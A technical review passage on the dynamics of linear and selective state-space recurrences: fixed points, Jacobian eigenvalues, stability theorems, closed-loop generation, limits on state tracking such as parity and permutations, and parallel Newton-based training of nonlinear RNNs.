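Bonassi, Andersson and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger statement in *Structured state-space models are deep Wiener models*. A Wiener model is a linear system followed by a fixed nonlinear function, and they treat an S4-style network as a series of such models. If every layer's eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude and the nonlinear functions have bounded slope, the network is *incrementally input-to-state stable*. This means that the distance between two runs is at most a term that depends on how far apart they started and fades with time, plus a term that depends on the largest difference between their inputs. Two runs with the same input therefore converge to each other even if that input keeps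 changing. *State-space fading memory* (Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues, 2026) lists periodic outputs in response to periodic inputs among the known consequences of this property. If the same ten tokens repeat forever, the stack converges to the same cycle whatever state it started in.

The design usually ensures that the condition on the eigenvalues holds. For example, one common parametrisation that Bonassi and colleagues describe writes each eigenvalue as $\exp(-e^{\mu} + i e^{\theta})$, which has magnitude below 1 for any values of $\mu$ and $\theta$. The condition on slopes can fail when a layer has an output gate, because the gate multiplies two signals together and the product can be arbitrarily steep. The published proposition as stated does not cover such layers, but the convergence argument for constant inputs does, since it needs only continuity.

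Wiring layers in series does not by itself prevent multistability. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) connects cells in a purely feedforward way, and each cell can still hold one of two states because the nonlinearity is inside its own recurrence. A nonlinear recurrence does not always have several stable states, however. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) constrains nonlinear networks to be *contracting*, which means that all trajectories converge exponentially to a single one. A fixed-point search on such a network would find one point per constant input, as it would in a stack of linear recurrences, but the eigenvalues around that point would still depend on the nonlinearity, unlike those of the linear stack.

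### The Jacobian of the whole stack

To see this, put the hidden states of all layers into one long vector and treat the stack as a single recurrent network. With two time-invariant layers, the first passes $\sigma(C_1 h^1_t)$ to the second, where the superscript is the layer number. The second layer's new state depends on its own old state through $A_2$. It also depends on the first layer's old state, by way of the first layer's new state. The chain rule gives

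$$J = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 & 0 \\ B_2\,\Sigma_t\, C_1 A_1 & A_2 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of $\sigma$ at the first layer's current output. The zero is there because the second layer's state has no effect on the first layer.

The matrix $J$ is block lower triangular, meaning that every block above the diagonal is zero, so the determinant of $J - \lambda I$ is the determinant of $A_1 - \lambda I$ times that of $A_2 - \lambda I$. The eigenvalues of $J$ are therefore those of $A_1$ together with those of $A_2$, at every state and for every input. The nonlinearity enters $J$ only through the slopes $\Sigma_t$, which drop out of the determinant. With more layers, $J$ is still block lower triangular, so its eigenvalues are still those of its diagonal blocks.

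The same holds if we linearise along a trajectory instead of at a fixed point. The product of the Jacobians of $k$ successive steps is also block lower triangular, with $A_1^k$ and $A_2^k$ on its diagonal.

### A two-layer example

Consider a network with one number per layer:

$$h^1_t = 0.9\,h^1_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad h^2_t = 0.5\,h^2_{t-1} + f(h^1_t).$$

With $f = \tanh$ and a constant input of 0.1, the first layer settles at $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ and the second at $\tanh(1)/(1-0.5)$, about 1.52. With an input of 0.2 the fixed point is (2, 1.93). The Jacobian is

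$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9\,f'(h^1_t) & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5 at both points. They stay there if a quite different function replaces tanh:

| $f(h)$ | $h^2$ at $u = 0.1$ | $h^2$ at $u = 0.2$ | Lower-left entry of $J$ at $u = 0.1$ and $0.2$ | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh(h)$ | 1.52 | 1.93 | 0.38 and 0.06 | 0.9, 0.5 |
| $h^2$ | 2 | 8 | 1.8 and 3.6 | 0.9, 0.5 |
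| $\sin(10h)$ | −1.09 | 1.83 | −7.55 and 3.67 | 0.9, 0.5 |
| 1 if $h > 1.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0.9, 0.5 |

The last network's output indicates whether the accumulated input has passed a threshold. The network with the sine responds to the same total very differently. From the eigenvalues alone, an analyst could tell that each network has two memories, with time constants of about nine steps and about one and a half steps, but could not tell the four networks apart.

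The location of the fixed point does depend on $f$. Sweeping the constant input traces out $h^2 = 2f(10u)$, which recovers the whole function. However, this only plots the network's response to constant inputs. In text, the token changes at every step, and the first layer needs 22 steps to cover 90% of the distance to its fixed point, so the fixed point moves before the state gets close to it.

The eigenvectors also change with $u$. In the tanh network, the slow mode with eigenvalue 0.9 points along (1, 0.94) when $u = 0.1$ and along (1, 0.16) when $u = 0.2$. The sentiment study needed eigenvectors as well as eigenvalues to show which words pushed the state along its line attractor. This part of the analysis therefore retains some information about the nonlinearity, but it has to be redone at every state.

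A layer stack can still do substantial nonlinear computation. Bainier and colleagues recall a theorem that Boyd and Chua proved in 1985 for systems with *fading memory*, in which the influence of old inputs gradually disappears. Under mild assumptions, a stable linear system followed by a nonlinear readout can approximate any time-invariant system of this kind as closely as desired. A model with a linear recurrence can therefore closely imitate many nonlinear recurrent networks. Its outputs would be nearly the same, but linearising it would reveal none of the original network's varying eigenvalues. How much of the computation fixed-point analysis can reveal thus depends on where the designer put the nonlinearity, even when the input-output behaviour is the same.

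### What transient growth can show

A displacement can grow before it shrinks, as the non-normal matrix in the previous section showed, and here the off-diagonal entries control that growth. In the two-layer example, a small displacement $d$ of the first layer's state changes the second layer's state $k$ steps later by

$$2.25\,f'(h^1)\,(0.9^k - 0.5^k)\,d,$$

assuming that the network is at its fixed point. With tanh and no input, $f'$ is 1 and the effect peaks at $1.36d$ on the third step. The displacement of the two layers together reaches 1.54 times its original size before it shrinks. With an input of 0.1, $f'$ is only 0.42, and the total displacement never exceeds its original size. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases. The difference in growth is a real effect of the nonlinearity, and it gives the strength and the timing of one layer's influence on the next.

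Control theory can express both parts in one definition. *R2DN* (2025) defines a model as contracting with rate $\alpha$ and overshoot $K$ if, after $t$ steps, any two runs with the same input are at most $K\alpha^t$ times their initial distance apart. The tanh example satisfies this for every input, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $K$ about 2.5. The eigenvalues limit how small $\alpha$ can be, and the nonlinear coupling affects $K$.

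Using transient growth as an explanation has two problems. The first is that it depends on the units of the hidden state. Doubling the second layer's input matrix and halving its readout doubles the off-diagonal entry without changing the model's outputs. Any growth figure should therefore measure the effect on an output, where this rescaling cancels. The second problem is that the slopes change with every token. Multiplying the relevant Jacobians along an actual text gives the derivative of a late output with respect to an early state, which is the gradient that training already computes. Such gradients can be useful, but fixed points play no part in computing them.

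### Selective layers

A selective layer computes $h_t = A(x_t)h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$. When the input is a constant $c$, $A(c)$ and $b(c)$ are constant too. If the eigenvalues of $A(c)$ are below 1 in magnitude, the only fixed point is $(I - A(c))^{-1}b(c)$. Higher layers receive converging inputs, so their transition matrices also converge. Once such a matrix is close to its limit, it shrinks differences between states by at least a fixed fraction per step in a suitable norm, so the earlier induction still applies. Mamba meets the eigenvalue condition for every input because its step size $\Delta_t$ is positive and $A$ is negative, which puts its transition entries $e^{\Delta_t A}$ strictly between 0 and 1.

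What changes is the meaning of the eigenvalues. The stack's Jacobian is still block lower triangular, but each diagonal block now depends on the input and on the states of the layers below. Suppose the second layer of the example becomes

$$h^2_t = (1-g_t)\,h^2_{t-1} + g_t\tanh(h^1_t), \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4(h^1_t - 1)}}.$$

The second layer's eigenvalue is 0.5 at the fixed point for $u = 0.1$ and 0.98 at the one for $u = 0.2$, so its content fades within a few steps in the first case but lasts about 55 steps in the second. Eigenvalues do reveal this nonlinear computation, which is one reason to measure them in trained models. But no layer's eigenvalues depend on that layer's own state, so a selective layer cannot store a bit the way the one-unit tanh network did.

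Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write one coordinate of a Mamba state in a form that makes its fixed point obvious:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)\,m_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}, \quad m_t = B_t u_t/\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the corresponding entry of $A$. Each step averages the old state with a target $m_t$ that the input determines. Under constant input the fixed point is simply the target, and the step size $\Delta$ has no direct effect on where it is. $\Delta$ only sets how fast the state gets there. Yet the input-dependent step size is what lets Mamba keep some tokens and skip others, so a catalogue of fixed points would leave out the most important part of the mechanism. (Mamba's released code replaces $(1-a_t)m_t$ with the simpler $\Delta_t B_t u_t$, which moves the fixed point about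 5% beyond the target when $\lambda\Delta = 0.1$ and to 2.3 times the target when $\lambda\Delta = 2$.)

Slow points don't help either. If filler tokens give $1 - a_t = 0.001$, each one moves the state by a thousandth of its distance to the target, so a search with a loose enough tolerance would report every state in the region as a slow point. In the sentiment networks, the slow points formed a line, and its direction was informative about the task. Here they fill the space, because the layer can hold any value while it processes filler.

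The one-fixed-point result can also have almost no practical use. Mamba's formula for the step size has no positive lower bound, so no single convergence rate holds for all inputs. Humphries and Midgley trained a small two-block model on one day of stock-exchange order data and computed the smallest step size they could guarantee for any input, which was about $10^{-21}$ on one version. This is a worst-case bound, not an observed value, but a coordinate with that step size would keep its content for longer than any practical sequence.

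They prove that small changes cannot keep accumulating. If two runs start from the same state, have the same targets within ±1, and use step sizes that differ by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$ at each step, their states are never more than 0.21 apart, however long the sequence. The bounds they built from this theorem for whole blocks were more than 100,000 times the largest changes that a gradient-based search could produce. This kind of stability theory rules out runaway behaviour, but it gives little information about how a trained block responds.

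*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves that the maximal Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba or Mamba-2 layer is never positive. This exponent is the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. The paper also claims that nearby trajectories end up at the same fixed point or cycle when the exponent is zero or negative. That is too strong for an exponent of exactly zero, because a layer whose state never decays also has exponent zero, and its nearby states can stay apart. The paper's experiments measured how reducing numerical precision changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Mamba's accuracy changed by an average of 0.10 or 0.48 percentage points, depending on the number format, and that of Pythia, a family of transformers, by 0.13 or 0.41. This fits the theorem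 but hardly tests it, since the transformers have no recurrence and did about equally well.

Constant inputs can be misleading when the transition matrices are not diagonal. Suppose that one token selects the first of these matrices and another token the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose two tokens select different transition matrices, each with 0.5 as its only eigenvalue. Repeating either token leads to a single stable fixed point, but the product of the two matrices can have an eigenvalue of about 4.49, in which case alternating the tokens makes the state grow without bound. Diagonal matrices with entries below 1 can't do this, which is an advantage of Mamba's design. For the general case, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025) prove in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous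 Gating* that the state stays bounded under bounded inputs if a single energy-like function decreases under every transition the input can select.

Zubić and Scaramuzza say that their test for Mamba's recurrence does not certify anything about a full network with normalisation and residual connections. They also used the test as a training penalty in a forecasting model that contains a Mamba branch. Across 28 combinations of dataset and forecasting horizon, the penalty reduced violations of the stability condition by about 92% and changed the forecasting error by less than 0.018%. Forecasts from corrupted inputs did not improve. At least in that model, making the recurrence violate the condition much less had almost no effect on what the network computed.

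### Linear attention without decay

The derivation does not cover plain linear attention, $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$, because its transition is the identity and every eigenvalue is exactly 1. If nothing is written ($v_t = 0$), every state is a fixed point. If the same non-zero key and value arrive at every step, there is no fixed point, and the state grows as $S_0 + t\,vk^{\top}$. The Hartman–Grobman theorem does not apply in the first case, but it isn't needed because the update is already linear. Neither case has an arrangement of fixed points to interpret. The layer stores whatever it receives, and all directions of the state persist equally.

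The original linear attention divides its output by a running total of the weights. Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the differences in Foundation Models*, absorb this division into the recurrence. The transition matrix becomes the identity multiplied by the ratio of the old total to the new one. Under constant input that starts at step 1, this ratio is $(t-1)/t$ at step $t$, so the state is a running average. The eigenvalue depends on how many tokens the layer has processed and approaches 1 as the text gets longer. The influence of an unusual first token then fades roughly as $1/t$, much more slowly than the exponential forgetting of a stable layer.

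Decay close to 1 gives something in between. With a fixed decay $\gamma$ and constant input, the state converges to $vk^{\top}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times a single write for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 times for $\gamma = 0.999$. *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of blow-up as the decay approaches 1 in a simplified model of Mamba-2 with random inputs. It also reports measurements of hidden states in a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model. On mathematical text, the largest state norm rose from 131 after 1,000 tokens to about 1,330 after 8,000, and was around 1,160 after 64,000. On books it rose from 159 to about 1,240. The paper interprets this as divergence, but the levelling off after 8,000 to 16,000 tokens looks more like very slow convergence to a bounded range. Either way, the states were far from their long-run size for the first several thousand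 tokens, so statements about where they would eventually settle do not describe how the model handles an ordinary document.

### Feeding the output back

Everything so far assumes that the input arrives from outside. In a closed loop, the model's output becomes its next input, so the upper layers can influence the lower ones. The entries above the diagonal blocks of the Jacobian are then no longer all zero, and the proof that there is only one fixed point no longer holds.

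One layer with one number is enough to show this. Take $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + u_t$ and feed back $u_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + \tanh(3h_{t-1}).$$

This is a classical nonlinear recurrence with fixed points at 0 and very close to ±2. The point at 0 is unstable because the slope there is 3.5, and the other two are stable because the slope there is about 0.5. With the feedback, the linear layer can store a bit, which it could not do alone.

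Feedback creates extra fixed points only if it is strong enough. Under constant input, the layer amplifies its input by a factor of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. If the feedback is $\tanh(gh)$, its steepest slope is $g$, and the extra fixed points exist only when $2g$ exceeds 1. This is an instance of a small-gain condition in control theory. Bainier and colleagues note that incremental stability survives an interconnection if the gain around the loop is small enough. Strong feedback with the right structure can also be harmless. *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive* (2023) gives a way to train the connections between contracting subnetworks that guarantees the combined system is contracting. So whether a particular model has several stable states in closed loop depends on its trained weights.

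*PhyxMamba* (2025) applies a closed loop of this sort to physics. This generative Mamba model continues recordings of chaotic systems, and its evaluation compares the Lyapunov exponents of the generated trajectories with the true ones. A Mamba layer on its own cannot have a positive exponent, so any sustained chaos in such a model must come through the feedback. For models of this type, it makes sense to compute the fixed points and eigenvalues of the complete loop.

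### When the output is a token

Language models run in closed loop only while they generate text. During training, and while they process a prompt, the next token comes from outside and the open-loop results apply in full. A model that classifies a film review never runs in closed loop. Feedback therefore restores the case for fixed-point analysis only during generation, and even there the case is weaker because the model feeds back a single token from a fixed vocabulary instead of a continuous signal.

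In greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest score. Small changes to the hidden state usually don't change the chosen token, so the slope of the feedback is zero except where the choice flips. In the one-number example, replacing $\tanh(3h)$ with the sign of $h$ gives the same two stable states at ±2 and the same threshold between them. The slope at both states is 0.5, which is the eigenvalue of the layer without feedback. Greedy decoding therefore restores multistability but not the information in the eigenvalues.

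If the layers are stable, the greedy loop also has at most one fixed point per token in the vocabulary. At a fixed point, the model emits the same token $w$ forever, so the state must be the stack's only fixed point under the constant input $w$. These points can be found without minimising anything, by feeding in $w$ repeatedly until the state settles and then checking whether $w$ has the highest score. By the same reasoning, a repeating phrase in a Mamba or S4 stack has at most one matching cycle of states. These fixed points and cycles describe a model stuck repeating itself, which does happen with greedy decoding and may be worth studying, but is not how the model produces ordinary text.

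Models often draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so a state that would otherwise be stable is only long-lived. In the one-number example, let the fed-back value be +1 or −1, with probabilities chosen so that the average is $\tanh(3h)$. At $h = 2$, the chance of drawing −1 is about one in 163,000. That draw drops the state to 0, from which it is equally likely to become positive or negative. With $\tanh(h)$ in place of $\tanh(3h)$, the chance of drawing −1 at $h = 2$ rises to about one in 56, and the stored bit soon becomes unreliable.

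The long-run behaviour of a randomly driven loop is a probability distribution over hidden states. *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (2025) defines the attractor of such a system on the space of these distributions. In the example with $\tanh(3h)$, the distribution has peaks near 2 and −2. The useful questions are how long the state stays near each peak and which draws make it leave. Torre and colleagues had to ask similar questions about their noise-driven networks.

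## What linear recurrence gives up, and attempts to train nonlinear recurrence in parallel

A stack of linear recurrences cannot store a bit by settling into one of two stable states while it processes a text. This limits *state tracking*, the ability to keep an exact record of a discrete state that changes with each input. Examples include following a coin under shuffled cups and working out a variable's value after a series of assignments in a program. Proofs about state tracking help with interpretation because they rule out some mechanisms in advance and describe others precisely enough for researchers to look for them.

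### Shuffling five objects

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved the best-known limit in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024). They showed that S4, Mamba and related models, whose transition matrices are either time-invariant or diagonal, can only solve problems in the circuit class $\mathrm{TC}^0$. A problem is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if circuits of logic gates can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length, and each gate may have any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

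The standard test case starts with five objects in a row. Each token rearranges them, and the model has to report the resulting order, which is one of 120. A parallel scan can merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, but the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. According to Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, this problem is complete for $\mathrm{NC}^1$, a class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. A fixed-depth solution to it would therefore give one for every problem in $\mathrm{NC}^1$. Most researchers expect that no such solution exists, but nobody has proved it, so the limit on S4 and Mamba for this task is conditional on that conjecture.

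The linear recurrence $h_t = P(x_t)h_{t-1}$, where each token selects a 5×5 permutation matrix $P$, solves the task exactly at any length, so linearity alone is not the obstacle. Its transition matrix changes from step to step and is not diagonal. Mamba cannot use this solution because its transition matrices are diagonal, a restriction that reduces the compute its scan needs.

Linear recurrences in general are also limited, though less severely. Merrill and colleagues place them in the class $\mathrm{PNC}^1$, whose problems can be solved by circuits only slightly deeper than the logarithm of the input length. Nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that probably need a depth of about the logarithm squared, or even more if their numbers have enough digits. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400. If the complexity classes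 differ as expected, nonlinear networks can do things that no linear recurrence can, but not all of them can be parallelised as well as linear recurrences. In experiments on deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, only the nonlinear networks performed well.

### Parity needs a sign change

Parity is the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. It is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, so the first theorem does not exclude it, and a linear recurrence with a single number can solve it:

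$$h_t = (1 - 2x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad h_0 = 1.$$

The state starts at 1. Each 0 in the input multiplies it by +1, and each 1 multiplies it by −1. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 gives the states −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final −1 means that the number of 1s is odd. This solution needs a transition that depends on the input and can be negative. S4's transition does not depend on the input, and Mamba's cannot be negative because its values lie between 0 and 1.

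Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrence needs a negative or complex eigenvalue to compute parity, and *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2025) explains why for diagonal layers. Suppose that every transition value is non-negative and the input is a long string of ones. Because the input is constant, each coordinate of the state settles or moves steadily in one direction until it runs out of numerical precision, but the correct answer keeps alternating.

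This argument does not cover stacks that combine the input dependence of Mamba layers with the negative eigenvalues of S4D layers. Khavari and colleagues prove that these stacks cannot compute parity either. A time-invariant S4D layer with eigenvalue −1 does alternate on a string of ones, but it fails on strings such as 010101…. Each block 01 changes the parity, while two steps of the layer multiply the state by $(-1)^2 = 1$, so the state does not alternate from block to block. An eigenvalue of $i$ would alternate here, since $i^2 = -1$, but fails in the same way on blocks of 0001, since $i^4 = 1$. The Mamba layers don't help, because a product of non-negative transition values is still non-negative.

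The proof covers stacks of S4D and Mamba layers with skip connections, at finite precision and without normalisation. Khavari and colleagues only hypothesise that linear stacks in general need both properties in the same layer. They trained small models to compute parity on eight-bit strings and tested them on strings of up to 10,000 bits. A classical recurrent network scored 100% at the training length and on longer strings. Two-layer S4D, Mamba and mixed models scored between 99.7% and 100% at the training length but about 50% on longer strings, which is no better than guessing. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so a high training score is weak evidence that a model has learned to track parity.

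### What more diagonal layers can add

Parity is easy in one respect, because the order of the bits does not matter. A group of reversible operations is *Abelian* if their order makes no difference. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a single diagonal layer, even one with complex-valued transitions that depend on the input, can track a group at finite precision if and only if the group is Abelian. With $k$ layers, the group must break down into a chain of $k$ Abelian pieces.

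The rearrangements of three objects break down into two. Label the corners of a triangle and allow it to be turned by a third of a circle or flipped over. A sign $s$ records which face is up, and a number $r$ records how many thirds it has turned. A flip changes $s$ to $-s$. A turn changes $r$ to $r + s$, because a turn counts in the opposite direction when the triangle is face down. Two diagonal layers can implement this:

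$$h^1_t = \pm h^1_{t-1}, \qquad h^2_t = e^{2\pi i\, s\, a_t/3}\; h^2_{t-1}.$$

The first layer's state changes sign at each flip and so stores $s$. In the second layer, $a_t$ is 1 for a turn and 0 for a flip. The layer-wise nonlinearity turns the sign stored in the first layer into a transition value for the second, which rotates the second layer's state one way or the other. An analyst who examined only the second layer would see the same token rotate the state sometimes forwards and sometimes backwards, without seeing that the direction depends on the sign stored in the first layer.

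The rearrangements of five objects do not break down into Abelian pieces, so no fixed number of diagonal layers can track them at finite precision. This result does not depend on any conjecture about circuits. Even when a solution exists, training may not find it. Shakerinava and colleagues report that models with enough layers to track groups in which order matters often failed to learn them.

### Why universality does not settle the matter

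Several theorems seem to suggest otherwise, including Boyd and Chua's result on fading memory, discussed earlier. Wang and Xue (2023) and Orvieto and colleagues also proved that linear recurrences combined with nonlinear maps can approximate a wide class of sequence functions. *Fixed-Point RNNs* (Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) states that a large enough model with input-dependent, non-diagonal transitions can approximate any function from an input path to a vector, as long as the inputs come from a bounded, closed set.

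A small example shows how such an approximation can coexist with the limits on parity. The recurrence

$$h_t = 0.1\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

turns the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 into the number 1.101. All four inputs are still there, with the latest first, and a sufficiently flexible nonlinear readout can compute their parity. It only has to give the right answer for 16 possible numbers. The same approach works for any fixed length, but strings of length $L$ give $2^L$ possible numbers, and the closest of them get ten times closer together with each added bit. Standard 32-bit arithmetic holds about seven decimal digits. Even a binary code would run out after about 24 bits. More state coordinates would postpone the failure without preventing it.

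The universality theorems either let the model grow to reach the desired accuracy on a bounded set of inputs or assume that the influence of old inputs fades. The impossibility theorems fix the model and its precision while the input length increases. Parity violates the fading assumption because changing the first bit changes the answer, however long ago that bit arrived. A model that succeeds on short strings may therefore be storing the string and looking up the answer, in which case it has no tracking mechanism to find.

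### Errors that a linear recurrence cannot remove

The transition values must also be nearly exact. If the parity recurrence adds an unwanted 0.01 at every step, a run of 100 zeros moves the state from −1 to 0, which erases the answer. A single disturbance also persists. If one moves the state from 1 to 0.8, the state can only be 0.8 or −0.8 from then on.

Putting a nonlinear function inside the recurrence changes this. The unit

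$$h_t = \tanh\bigl(2(1 - 2x_t)\,h_{t-1}\bigr)$$

also changes sign at each 1, but it stores the parity near 0.96 or −0.96. If something moves the state from 0.96 to 0.76 and zeros follow, the next values are 0.91, 0.95 and 0.96. An extra 0.01 at every step shifts the stored values by about 0.01, and the shift does not grow.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that the weakness belongs to every exact linear tracker. Take a sequence of inputs that leaves every discrete state where it was, such as two ones in the parity task. Its combined effect on the hidden state is $h \mapsto Ah + b$ for some matrix $A$ and vector $b$. If the hidden states $c$ and $c'$ represent two different discrete states, both have to return to themselves, so $Ac + b = c$ and $Ac' + b = c'$. Subtracting gives

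$$A(c - c') = c - c'.$$

The matrix therefore leaves the direction from $c$ to $c'$ unchanged, along with any error in that direction. These are the errors that matter, because they move one representation towards another. A nonlinear readout can mask a small error in its output, but it cannot put the corrected value back into the layer's state.

Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the greatest length at which accuracy was still at least 90%, for one layer and then for two. "Fail" means that training never reached the full 60 tokens.

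| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Rearranging three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | fail / 60 | fail / 60 | fail / fail |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | fail / 100 | fail / 200 |
| Linear network with an input gate | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Classical tanh network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

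Gated DeltaNet is a linear-attention model with a non-diagonal transition matrix, whereas Mamba's is diagonal. A one-layer Mamba with negative eigenvalues correctly tracked rearrangements of three objects for 100 tokens, although Shakerinava and colleagues had proved that no single diagonal layer can do this at every length. A linear model can evidently learn a solution that works for a limited length.

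To find out when such solutions fail, Chung and colleagues compared the spread of hidden states that represent the same discrete state with the smallest distance between the centres of different groups. When accuracy fell below 90%, the median ratio of spread to distance was 0.97, so the two were about equal. The time when the ratio first stayed above 0.5 predicted how long a model would last before failing, with a correlation of 0.87 between the logarithms of the two times.

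They also added noise to the hidden state at step 20. The tanh network reduced the disturbance by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. Mamba reduced it too, but only through the decay that also erases what the model has stored. Nonlinearity did not always help. Networks that only rescaled the whole state vector at each step failed to rearrange three objects, while networks with tanh, ReLU, maximum or minimum functions kept doing so for 1,000 tokens.

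These figures come from the best of 81 training runs for each model, task and depth, so typical runs may do worse. The linear network with an input gate also reached the longest test on the hardest task, so a linear network can succeed at a useful length. Chung and colleagues do not claim that linear recurrences are unsuitable for modelling sequences in general. How much the limits matter for ordinary text depends on how often it requires long, exact tracking.

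### Solving for all the states at once

Designers accept these limits because a linear recurrence is easy to train in parallel. Newton's method offers a way to parallelise nonlinear recurrences as well. Lim and colleagues applied it to recurrent networks in an algorithm called DEER, which treats the whole sequence of hidden states as the unknown in one large system of equations. It works as follows:

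1. Guess all the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ at once, for example by setting them to zero.
2. At each guessed state, compute the next state $F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and the Jacobian $J_t$. All steps can run in parallel.
3. Replace the recurrence with its linear approximation around the guesses:

$$h_t^{\text{new}} = F(h_{t-1}^{\text{old}}, x_t) + J_t\,(h_{t-1}^{\text{new}} - h_{t-1}^{\text{old}}).$$

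4. Solve this linear recurrence with a parallel scan.
5. Use the result as the next guess, and repeat until it stops changing.

The approximation is the one that fixed-point analysis uses, except that the algorithm takes it at every guessed state instead of at a resting point. For the one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ from earlier, let the state start at −0.96 and let an input of 3 arrive at step 1, followed by zeros. Newton's method then gives:

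| Step | Guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.586 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.173 | 0.987 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.346 | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.956 |

Each round makes at least one more state exact, so a sequence of length $T$ never needs more than $T$ rounds. If it needs close to $T$ rounds, stepping through the sequence is faster, so the method helps only when later states also converge early, as they do in this example. The estimates can also overflow. Here the slope at zero is 2, so the first round's estimates roughly double at every step, and by step 130 they would exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold.

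The amount of computation is another obstacle, because each merge in the scan multiplies two Jacobians, which are usually dense matrices. Quasi-Newton versions reduce this work by keeping only the diagonal of each Jacobian, but they can need many more rounds. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) compares both methods on the five-object task, written as a linear recurrence. Newton's method finishes in one round because the linear approximation is exact, whereas the quasi-Newton version needs nearly as many rounds as there are steps. On a GRU, both converge quickly.

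### Runs with billions of parameters

In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) avoided the computationally demanding Jacobians by making the recurrent weight matrices of the GRU and LSTM diagonal, so that the units in a layer no longer influence one another directly. Newton's method then converged in three iterations in every case they tested. Their software ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step implementation. For sequences of 512 tokens, the fastest version of the GRU layer took less than half as long as Mamba's layer.

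They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters, which they describe as a first for classical nonlinear networks. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 8.62, the modified LSTM 9.16, the modified GRU 9.19 and a transformer 9.55. The modified LSTM and GRU therefore had no advantage over Mamba-2 in ordinary language modelling. But on parity, single layers of the modified GRU and LSTM scored 100%, against 51% for Mamba-2.

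In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) doubt that Newton's method is the right approach for large models, because Jacobians require memory, the number of iterations is unpredictable, and diagonal weights reduce expressive power. Their own nonlinear layer runs one step at a time. Like linear attention, it has a matrix as its hidden state, which lets the network store more information and makes better use of the hardware. They attribute the poor language modelling of earlier nonlinear networks mainly to small hidden states.

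In a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with attention layers, this design reduced perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5 compared with a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, while using recurrent states a third of the size. Replacing one recurrent layer of an existing hybrid with a nonlinear one brought similar accuracy gains and barely slowed training. If that result holds up, a designer can mix linear and nonlinear recurrent layers, keeping the sequential computation small enough to run without a parallel solver.

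Newton's method is particularly problematic for chaotic systems because the products of their Jacobians grow exponentially. To counter this, Hess, Götz and Durstewitz (2026), in *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, pull the state part of the way towards the training data at every step. When the data determine the whole state, a pull of strength $\alpha$ multiplies the Jacobian by $1 - \alpha$, and a large enough $\alpha$ makes differences between trajectories shrink.

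This was up to 870 times faster than sequential training for a network with four state units and sequences of 32,768 steps. For one larger system, it reduced training time from an estimated 34 hours to about ten minutes. Keeping only the diagonal of the Jacobian worked badly here. It took about 100 times as many rounds, and 14 of 20 runs diverged when the network could observe only one of three variables.

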